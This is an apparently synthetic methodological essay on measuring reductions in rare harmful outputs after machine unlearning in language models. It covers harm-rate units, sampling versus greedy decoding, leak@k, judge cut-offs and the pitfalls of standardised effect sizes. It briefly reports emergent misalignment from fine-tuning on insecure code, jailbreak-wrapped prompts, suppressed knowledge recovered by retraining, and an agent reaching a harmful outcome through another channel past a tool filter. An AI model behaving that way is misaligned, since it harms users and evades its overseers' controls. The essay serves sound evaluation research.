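# Measuring reductions in rare harmful outputs after machine unlearning: effect sizes, tests and uncertainty

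## Unlearning and the problem of rare harmful outputs

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a specified behaviour or piece of knowledge. Some of the early interest came from privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. A company that has trained a model on someone's records needs a way to remove the influence of those records, and training a new model from scratch is usually too expensive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have widened the demand for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives safety, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons. Harmful outputs, such as violent advice or help with fraud, fall under safety.

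Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling that last use "unlearning". They want to reserve the term for the deletion of a precisely specified set of training data. On their definition, a model trained on data D has unlearned a subset F only if it is (approximately) indistinguishable from a model trained on D without F. They argue that making a model stop producing harmful text is a different goal, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that must not help with bombs should withhold only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use the term more broadly. They distinguish exact unlearning (equivalence to the retrained model), approximate unlearning (a statistical version of that equivalence)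 and heuristic unlearning, which aims at a model that refuses to generate the unwanted content. Most work on harmful outputs is heuristic in this sense.

The dispute affects measurement, because the strict definition makes the retrained model's behaviour the target, whatever that behaviour is, while the looser one asks for as little harm as possible. It also limits what a low rate of harmful outputs can establish. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish removal from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence recoverable. Feng and colleagues cite a striking case: an unlearned model answered 29.9% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly, and further training on just five examples of material it was meant to keep raised that to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning.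 (They also warn that such retraining can itself teach a model new material, so the recovery is not clean proof of suppression.)

Unlearning is attractive as a way to reduce harmful outputs largely because the examples it needs are easier to collect. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of the time, needs people to write good answers. Unlearning needs only bad ones, which developers can collect from user reports or by deliberately provoking the model. Their basic technique was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's internal weights to make harmful text less probable. On 200 harmful prompts not used in unlearning, the share of harmful outputs fell from between 51.5% and 53% to between 1% (two outputs) and 7%, depending on the model and the variant of the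 method. Most of the new outputs were blank space or nonsense, which Yao and colleagues accepted as the best one can expect without examples of good answers.

### How an evaluation runs

The evaluator picks a set of prompts and samples one or more outputs from the model for each. A judge, more often a model than a person, labels each output harmful or harmless or gives it a severity score. The evaluator then calculates the rate of harmful outputs or the mean severity score.

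In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. This caused emergent misalignment, meaning that the model also started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then tried several ways of suppressing the behaviour, including gradient ascent. To measure the effect, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and a second language model scored how well-aligned each answer was. The misalignment rate, the share of answers that scored below a fixed threshold, was 1.45% for the original model, 29.5% after training on insecure code, and 4.28% after gradient ascent. The mean scores were about 83, 66 and 79, respectively.

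Other studies measure harm differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge to score harm on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) averages the scores of an automated toxicity detector without a cut-off. Results also depend on how outputs are drawn. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that models that seem to have forgotten something under greedy decoding often produce it when the evaluator samples with some randomness, as deployed systems commonly do.

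A harm rate is the probability that a particular judge labels an output harmful, given particular prompts and sampling settings. The percentage in a results table is only an estimate of this probability. Changing the judge alone can change the rate substantially. When He and colleagues tried three other judges on the original GPT-OSS-20B, its misalignment rate was between 1% and 1.5% with two of them and 13% with the third.

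Three models recur in these comparisons. The starting model is the model before unlearning, the unlearned model is the same model afterwards, and the reference model is one that never trained on the harmful material. In He and colleagues' study, the starting model is the one with the 29.5% rate, and the reference model is the original GPT-OSS-20B. The meaning of "base" differs between papers. Feng and colleagues use "base model" for the starting model, while He and colleagues use "base" for the reference model.

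A reference model, as Yoon and colleagues strictly define it, would have to be retrained from scratch, which Yao and colleagues ruled out as prohibitively expensive for large models. Evaluators often use a substitute, either the model from before the harmful training or a related model given similar training on harmless data.

### Two ways for a control to be near zero

Papers often call the comparison model "the control", so a reader who learns that the control's harm rate was near zero still doesn't know which model had that rate.

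The reference model may produce almost no harmful outputs. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the control was trained on secure code instead, and the rates were 7.5% and 0.2%. A near-zero reference rate mostly helps the evaluator, because it suggests that the harmful training caused the harm and gives unlearning a clear standard to reach. But when unlearning succeeds, the unlearned model's rate is also near zero, and the comparison is difficult because it rests on a handful of harmful outputs from each model.

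A reference may not be close to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark whose interpretation depends on harmless controls, reports an average shift towards misalignment of −0.023 across 104 of them. Yet one control, a model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the starting model gave harmful outputs 79.18% of the time, the reference model, fine-tuned afresh on only the retained data, 53.92%, and the unlearned model 3.45%. That is an excellent result for reducing harm, but it appears to fail the strict definition of unlearning because the unlearned model behaves very differently from one that never saw the deleted data.

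The other possibility is that the starting model's harm rate was already close to zero. This is common now, because developers give most chat models safety training before release. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five such models, taking one greedy output per request, and four of the five answered at most 1.6% of them (about five) harmfully. Unlearning has very little to remove from those four models, at least on that test. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, had the same problem when testing a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field such as medicine. On two sets of plainly worded harmful questions, their four starting models had harm rates between 0% and 8.8%. After unlearning, nearly all the rates were 0.0%. One model started at 0.0% on one of the sets, so no method could have shown an improvement there.

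The harm rate cannot fall by more than its starting value, so a small drop from a small rate is weak evidence of how strong the method is. A harder test can raise the starting rate and allow a larger drop. When Sasaki and colleagues wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, the starting rates rose to between 10.2% and 52.5%, and their method brought them all to 0.3% or less. The size of the drop also depends on which model is used as the starting point. Training on medical data alone, with no unlearning, raised the smallest Llama model's rate on one set of plain questions from 7% to 16%. The unlearned model's rate was zero, so an evaluator who compares it with the medically trained version will report a drop of 16 percentage points instead of 7.

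### Some statistical terms

A comparison from Yao and colleagues is useful for introducing the vocabulary because it involves no rare events. On 200 harmful prompts, their judge flagged 106 outputs (53%) from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After further training on ordinary books, with no unlearning, the judge flagged 69 (34.5%).

An **effect size** measures how large a difference is. The simplest one here is the risk difference, one harm rate minus the other, which is 18.5 percentage points. Another is the risk ratio, the second rate divided by the first, which is 0.65.

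A **test statistic** measures how far the data are from what we would expect if there were no real difference, usually in units of chance variation. If the two true rates were equal and all 400 outputs were independent, chance would typically move the observed difference by about 5 points. Dividing the observed difference of 18.5 points by 5 gives a test statistic of about 3.7.

The **p-value** is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that extreme if there were no real difference. Here it is about 0.0002. People often misread it as the probability that there is no difference. It does not directly measure how large the difference is.

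A **confidence interval** is a range of plausible values for the true effect. The procedure used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% interval for the risk difference here is about 9 to 28 percentage points.

Suppose the same two percentages had come from a tenth as many prompts. The effect size would still be 18.5 points, but the test statistic would drop to about 1.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.24. The interval would run from roughly −12 to 49 points, which includes no change. Readers therefore need to know both how large a difference is and how sure one can be that it exists, because they can't infer one from the other.

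All of these calculations use a normal approximation, which works well enough when harmful and harmless outputs are both common. It becomes unreliable when counts are small, such as four harmful outputs from one model and one from another. Cohen's d, a widely used effect size that divides the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation, is also misleading for such data.

### A running example

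In this invented example, an evaluator draws five responses from each model to each of 200 prompts, for a total of 1,000 responses per model. A judge labels each response harmful or harmless.

| Model | Harmful responses (of 1,000) | Observed harm rate | Prompts with at least one harmful response (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 5.0% | 18 |
| Unlearned model | 4 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Reference model | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |

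The two prompts that still draw harmful responses from the unlearned model are among the 18 that drew them from the starting model. The example partly fits both situations described above, because the reference rate is almost zero and the starting model's rate is only 5%, so unlearning can reduce it by at most five percentage points.

Most of the entries behind this table are zeros. **Zero-inflated data** contain far more zeros than a standard distribution would produce. If every response from the starting model had the same independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 155 of the 200 prompts would yield no harmful response. In the example, 182 yield none, and the other 18 account for all 50 harmful responses. Because of this clustering, the 1,000 responses also carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Severity scores would also be mostly zero, with a few positive values.

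An evaluator would want to use this table to answer three questions. The first is whether harm fell, which means comparing the starting model's 50 harmful responses with the unlearned model's 4. The second is how much harm remains in the unlearned model. Someone deciding whether to release it will care more about how high the true rate could be than about the observed 0.4%. The third is whether the unlearned model, with 4 harmful responses, matches the reference, with 1. The evaluator has to specify beforehand how close would count as a match.

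## Deciding what to count

In the running example, 5% of the starting model's responses were harmful (50 of 1,000), and 9% of the prompts (18 of 200) drew at least one harmful response. Both figures are correct measures of how often the model is harmful, but they count different things and lead to different effect sizes. An evaluator has to choose between them before calculating anything else.

### Four quantities

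Suppose an evaluator draws $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and the judge labels $c_i$ of the responses to prompt $i$ harmful. The harm rate per response is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of responses:

$$\text{harm rate per response}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The share of prompts with at least one harmful response ignores how many there were:

$$\text{share of prompts}=\frac{\text{number of prompts with } c_i\ge 1}{n}$$

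In the running example, $n$ is 200 and $m$ is 5.

| Model | Harm rate per response | Share of prompts with at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50/1,000 = 5.0% | 18/200 = 9.0% |
| Unlearned model | 4/1,000 = 0.4% | 2/200 = 1.0% |
| Reference model | 1/1,000 = 0.1% | 1/200 = 0.5% |

Unlearning removed 92% of the harm by the first measure and 89% by the second. The choice of measure has a larger effect on the comparison with the reference model. The unlearned model's figure is four times the reference's if we count responses, but twice if we count prompts. The share of prompts also depends on how many responses the evaluator drew. Extra responses can raise this share but never lower it, so 9% from five responses per prompt is not comparable with 9% from fifty.

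A third quantity makes this dependence explicit. It is the chance that someone who tries a prompt $k$ times gets at least one harmful response. If each independent attempt at prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing harm, the chance is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, which the evaluator then averages over prompts. Nobody knows the $p_i$, and putting $c_i/m$ in their place gives too low an answer on average when $k$ is 2 or more. An unbiased estimate asks what share of the possible sets of $k$ responses includes a harmful one:

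$$\text{chance of harm in } k \text{ attempts}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right]$$

Suppose two of a prompt's five responses are harmful and $k$ is 2. Three of the ten possible pairs of responses contain no harm, so the estimate for that prompt is 0.7. With $k=1$ the formula gives the harm rate per response, and with $k=m$ it gives the share of prompts with at least one harmful response. It does not work for $k$ larger than $m$. We can't estimate what would happen in 100 attempts from five responses per prompt unless we assume something about the prompts that produced no harm in five.

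When harm is concentrated in a few prompts, as in the running example, putting the overall harm rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ overestimates the share of prompts that produce harm at least once in $k$ attempts. For the starting model with five attempts, the formula gives 23%, but the observed share is 9%.

The fourth quantity is the mean severity score. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$, it is

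$$\text{mean severity}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}$$

Scoring how harmful each response is keeps information that a yes-or-no label loses. But on a scale from 0 to 1, ten responses that score 0.1 add as much to the total as one that scores 1.0, and few people would consider those equally bad.

The choice should depend on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. For ordinary use, the harm rate per response is the natural quantity, because multiplying it by the number of queries gives the expected number of harmful responses. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the model will produce about one a day. For deliberate misuse, the chance of harm in $k$ attempts is more relevant, since an attacker can retry and may need to succeed only once. The harm rate per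 response is probably the better default for unlearning, because its expected value doesn't depend on $m$. If evaluators also publish the counts $c_i$, readers can work out the second and third quantities.

### The Claude 2 figures

Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card, or technical summary, for Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, or 1,640 in all, and found four cases in which the response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Gizmodo reported this as four cases out of 328, which a reader would naturally take to mean one response per prompt.

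The rate per prompt is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not include the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which narrows the range only to between 5 and 18. If Anthropic used a different rule, such as judging the five responses together, these limits may not hold.

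The running example would have the same problem if the evaluator sampled five responses to each of 200 prompts but reported only that 18 prompts produced at least one harmful response. The number of harmful responses could then be anywhere from 18 to 90 out of 1,000, a rate of 1.8% to 9%.

Kaur recommends that evaluators report exact counts of harmful outcomes and of trials, in the same unit, along with the number of responses per prompt. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Human testers often adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Kaur argues that such a campaign is a single trial, however many prompts it contains, and that an independent repetition has to start over with a different tester or random seed.

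### What one greedy output misses

Many evaluations take a single greedy output per prompt, which estimates none of the four quantities. Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal 90% of the time and with agreement 10%, and this beginning determines the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding will produce the refusal every time, no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test, but users of a deployed system that samples its outputs will get the harmful answer one time in ten.

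Reisizadeh and colleagues show that unlearned models can still produce supposedly forgotten answers when sampled. Greedy decoding never produces the first fragment of such an answer, but sampling sometimes does. The model then assigns much higher probability to the following fragments and tends to produce the rest of the answer.

Greedy decoding can also overstate harm. If a prompt's most likely answer is harmful but has a probability of only 60%, a greedy test will count the prompt as harmful every time. But this can't happen on prompts that rarely produce harmful answers. If nearly all prompts are of that kind after unlearning, as one hopes, a greedy test will mostly underestimate harm.

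After the greedy test described earlier, Angell and colleagues measured the size of the effect. They sampled 10,000 outputs from each of the same five models for each of the test's 313 harmful requests. The requests contained no jailbreaks, and the judge and its cut-off stayed the same.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
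|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe in the greedy test, but repeated sampling reveals large differences between them and changes their ranking. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order had reversed by 1,000 samples per request, and after 10,000 samples, Llama was 10 percentage points worse.

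A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm per attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 10,000 attempts, so a model can produce harm on a large share of requests even if very few of its responses are harmful. The 74% result for Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not mean that 74% of its responses are harmful. Judge errors add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, independently each time, it would flag about 63% of requests for a model that never produced a harmful output. The right-hand column is best read as evidence that the probability of harm is above zero on many requests where the greedy test finds nothing, but its exact values depend heavily on the judge.

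Sampling at this scale took over three million outputs per model. Angell and colleagues later developed a more efficient method based on importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results.

### Probabilistic evaluation of unlearning

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) introduced the idea of judging unlearning by a model's whole distribution of outputs. They sample many answers to a prompt and score each from 0 to 1 for how much forgotten information it leaks. From these scores they calculate an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

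When the score is simply yes or no, their bound is the upper end of an exact interval: the highest leak probability at which so few leaks would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For graded scores, they bound the probability that an answer scores above some level $x$. With $N$ sampled answers and a permitted error probability $\alpha$, the bound is

$$(\text{share of answers scoring above } x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

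The added margin makes the second bound poorly suited to rare events. With 1,024 answers and $\alpha$ at 5%, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the bound is at least 3.8% even if no answer scores above $x$. By comparison, the yes-or-no bound is 0.29% when none of the 1,024 answers leaks.

Scholten and colleagues first tested a version of Llama 2 that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. (An upper bound above 10% is weaker than an observed rate above 10%. With 28 samples or fewer, a question with no leaks at all would have a 95% bound that high.)

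They also compared four existing unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. For two of the methods, including gradient ascent, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, at about 0.3, but individual answers varied considerably. A greedy test can therefore match the average and still miss the worst answers. When they gave harmful requests to ordinary chat models, greedy decoding also consistently understated the toxicity of sampled answers.

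Scholten and colleagues suggest a simpler score for use during development, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. It penalises a model whose answers are usually safe but occasionally very bad. When harm is rare, however, the standard deviation makes up most of the score. Across all 1,000 responses in the running example, the score falls by 73%, from 0.49 for the starting model to 0.13 for the unlearned one, although the harm rate falls by 92%.

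Reisizadeh and colleagues object that these metrics describe a single answer and so miss how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. This is easy to fix for yes-or-no scores, because a bound on one attempt implies a bound on $k$ attempts. If the leak probability is at most 10%, the chance of a leak in ten independent attempts is at most about 65%. Their own metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers, averaged over prompts. With yes-or-no scores, this is the chance of harm in $k$ attempts, and they estimate it with the formula given above. For graded scores, they sort the answers from lowest to highest and work out how often each would be the worst in a random set of $k$. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and taking the worst would give a noisier estimate. They drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated leak@k for values of $k$ up to 128.

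On TOFU, a small Llama model was trained to forget 20 of the 200 authors. An automated check tested whether each response implied the correct answer. The most widely used method here is negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model with the unwanted answers as bad examples. The results below are for unrestricted sampling from the model's own probabilities.

| Model or method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
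|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Reference model (retrained without the 20 authors) | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' entropy penalty | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

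A high leak@k is evidence of remaining knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the reference model's value at the same $k$. The reference model was not trained on the 20 authors, yet it "leaked" 62.2% of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably through lucky guesses and errors by the automated check. BLUR-NPO and LoUK both leaked less than that. These results complicate Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget.

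The choice of $k$ also affects which method looks best. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings were stable in almost all settings, but LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in one attempt and slightly more in 128. Scholten and colleagues designed the entropy penalty to make answers to forgotten questions less varied. It reduced leakage in their own tests but made NPO slightly worse here. The last row is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the material to forget. That is close to training on the test, so a very low score is less surprising. PMC also scored low, but its performance on the authors it was supposed to remember fell by about a third.

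Leakage also grew with $k$ on MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles, where NPO's average word-overlap score rose from 0.23 with one attempt to 0.94 with 128. On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, the RMU method also leaked more with repeated attempts, but NPO's accuracy stayed at 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. NPO's free-form answers were gibberish and leaked nothing. A model can therefore score zero on this metric because it can no longer answer coherently on the topic.

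Sampling settings matter as much as $k$. One common setting, top-p, limits each choice to the most probable word fragments whose combined probability reaches $p$. With $p$ at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely increased over 128 attempts, even at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1.0. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in deployment should use the deployed system's settings and report them.

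### What counts as harmful

All the yes-or-no quantities depend on the judge's criterion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a model into harmful behaviour. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Fourteen of the 76 used lists of refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. This method would be particularly bad for unlearning, because Yao and colleagues' unlearned models mostly produced blank space or nonsense, and it would count nearly all of that as harmful.

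When the judge gives a severity score, the evaluator must also choose a cut-off for counting a response as harmful. Wan and colleagues applied different cut-offs to the same scores for 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, a cut-off of 3 gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published work does, gave 1.3%. With a second judge, which used a scale of 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most scores were near either end of the scale. The cut-off matters most when many responses have intermediate scores.

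The choice of cut-off can also change the measured effect of an intervention. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines a method that trains a model to answer consistently. A judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below a cut-off counted as misaligned. Across 75 training runs, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20, 4.3 with the default of 30, and 6.7 with 40. The direction of the effect was the same in more than 96% of runs at every cut-off, so the conclusion that misalignment fell is solid. But the training mostly removed borderline answers, those scoring between 20 and 40, and had less effect on the worst ones. Reporting only the 6.7-point drop would give too favourable an impression.

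A yes-or-no criterion can also miss serious behaviour. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents on a severity scale. In its experiments, a filter on the agent's tools reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 because the agent found another channel.

Using the mean severity score still involves an implicit choice about cut-offs. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the harm rate averaged over every possible cut-off, with equal weight on each. By choosing a single cut-off, the evaluator at least makes clear which responses matter to them.

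The evaluator should fix the cut-off before seeing the results. Otherwise they can easily choose the one that shows the largest improvement, even unintentionally, and the usual p-values and intervals assume that the cut-off was not chosen this way. Small counts increase the temptation. In the running example, the unlearned model has four harmful responses, so a cut-off that excludes two of them would halve its rate. Kaur recommends publicly registering the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. The evaluator should also register the choice of judge, main quantity and $k$.

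Other cut-offs are still useful as a check. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recalculates its results for 15 combinations of thresholds, five for misalignment and three for the coherence of the answer, to see whether the ranking of models changes. An evaluator can do the same without sampling new answers, as long as the headline result still uses the cut-off fixed in advance.

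## Why Cohen's d misleads when most outputs score zero

An evaluator comparing two harm rates may want to express the difference as a standardised effect size, which measures it in standard deviations (SDs). The SD describes how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The best-known standardised effect size is Cohen's d, for which Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When most outputs score zero, the same difference in harm rates can produce a very small or very large d, depending on choices that have little to do with the models.

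### The formulas

Suppose two groups of responses have means $M_1$ and $M_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$. Cohen's d divides the difference in means by a pooled SD:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}},\qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

In small samples d tends to overestimate the true effect. Hedges' g corrects for this:

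$$g=d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)$$

With 1,000 responses from each model, the correction is less than 0.04%, so g and d are practically the same number. Glass's delta uses the SD of the control group alone:

$$\Delta=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends Glass's delta whenever the two SDs differ substantially, for example because a treatment changed how much people vary as well as their average. That is reasonable advice for something like test scores. But with yes-or-no outcomes, the SDs nearly always differ when the rates do. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one 0, the mean is the harm rate $p$ and the SD is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For equal numbers of responses, and with model 2 as the control, the formulas become

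$$d=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{2}}},\qquad \Delta=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

When the harm rate $p$ is small, the SD is roughly $\sqrt{p}$. It is 0.218 at a harm rate of 5% and 0.032 at 0.1%. An evaluator who follows the usual advice therefore divides by a number that approaches zero as the control's harm rate falls.

Severity scores have the same problem. If a share $\pi$ of responses have a score above zero, and those scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance (the square of the SD) across all responses is

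$$\pi\sigma^2+\pi(1-\pi)\mu^2$$

This also approaches zero as $\pi$ does. Scores that are mostly zero are common in work on language models. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) reports that 91.85% of its scores are exactly zero and warns that a model based on the normal distribution may fit them poorly.

### A control that is almost never harmful

In the running example, the starting model has a harm rate of 5% and the reference model 0.1%. With the reference model as the control, Glass's delta is 0.049 divided by 0.0316, or 1.55, almost twice Cohen's threshold for a large effect. The table below keeps the starting model at 5% and changes only the reference model's rate.

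| Reference model's harm rate | Risk difference (percentage points) | Glass's delta | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.999 | 15.8 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 5.0 | undefined | 0.32 |

When the reference rate is far below the starting rate, delta is roughly $p_1/\sqrt{p_2}$. Making the reference rate 100 times lower therefore makes delta about ten times larger, even though the starting model is the same in every row and the risk difference hardly changes. If the reference rate is zero, the denominator is zero and delta is undefined. Code that adds a tiny constant such as $10^{-8}$ to the denominator to avoid the error would report an effect size of five million.

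The control rate can be zero in practice. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a Qwen model whose misalignment rate before any harmful training was zero on every set of questions. Nadaf points out that any fixed gap produces an arbitrarily large d as the SD approaches zero, and therefore draws no conclusions from standardised effect sizes.

The evaluator doesn't know the reference model's true rate and has to estimate that model's SD from a few harmful responses. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the evaluator draws 1,000 independent responses. The number of harmful responses will often be 0, 1 or 2, and delta depends heavily on which. In this table, the starting model's observed rate stays at 5%.

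| Harmful responses from the reference model | Probability of this count | Risk difference (percentage points) | Glass's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5.0 | undefined |
| 1 | 37% | 4.9 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 18% | 4.8 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Increasing the number of harmful responses from one to two lowers the risk difference by 2% and delta by 31%. More than a third of the time, the evaluator would be unable to calculate delta.

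### Averaging before dividing

Cohen's d looks much steadier in the first table because the starting model's SD keeps the pooled SD away from zero. It is no longer steady if the evaluator calculates it from averages.

Cohen's d becomes much larger if the evaluator repeats the 1,000-response evaluation several times for each model and calculates d from the harm rates of the runs. The average of $m$ independent responses has an SD of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, so averaging divides the SD by $\sqrt{m}$ and multiplies d by the same amount. The two models still differ by 4.9 percentage points, but the pooled SD drops from 15.6 points to about 0.49, and d rises from 0.31 to about 10. With 100 responses per run, d would be about 3. Variation between runs beyond sampling error would increase the SD and make d smaller. With three runs per model, Hedges' g only reduces the 10 to 8.

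A d calculated from run averages behaves like a test statistic. According to Lakens, the test statistic for two groups of $n$ values each is $d\sqrt{n/2}$. A per-response d of 0.31 from 1,000 responses per model therefore gives a test statistic of about 7, and the d calculated from run averages is $\sqrt{2}$ times that. Like the test statistic, it grows with the number of responses, which an effect size should not do.

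This probably explains a published result. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested whether worked examples in a prompt help models sort 200 news articles into four topics. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two, and they report a Cohen's d of 10.98 for the improvement. They attribute this value partly to the wide gap between the means and partly to near-zero variance when the model had no examples, because it failed very consistently. They also warn against treating the figure as precise.

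Near-zero variance is hard to reconcile with their other results. Right-or-wrong answers have close to their largest possible SD when a model is right about half the time. The 95% interval is also wider for the score without examples (0.461 to 0.589) than for the score with two examples (0.819 to 0.910). Their formula calls for the SD across individual articles, which gives a d of about 0.8 if we treat the F1 scores as the share of articles the model got right. The reported value is about $\sqrt{200}$, or 14, times as large, which suggests that they divided by the SD of an average over 200 articles.

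Dwivedi and Soni's results for two other models support this reading. Gemini Flash Lite improved with a d of 1.70 and GPT-4o-mini with a d of 2.14, both "very large" on the scale they use, yet the p-values were 0.23 and 0.12. With 200 articles in each condition, a per-article d of 1.70 would give a test statistic of 17 and a p-value near zero. Dividing the two reported d values by $\sqrt{200}$ gives 0.12 and 0.15, which would produce p-values of about 0.23 and 0.13, almost exactly those reported.

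Llama 3.1 8B still showed a large improvement. Its F1 score rose by 34 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. That increase is more informative than the Cohen's d of 10.98.

### When removing all harm counts as a small effect

Calculated from single responses, Cohen's d has the opposite fault. If unlearning takes a model from a harm rate of $p$ to exactly zero, the formula simplifies to

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}$$

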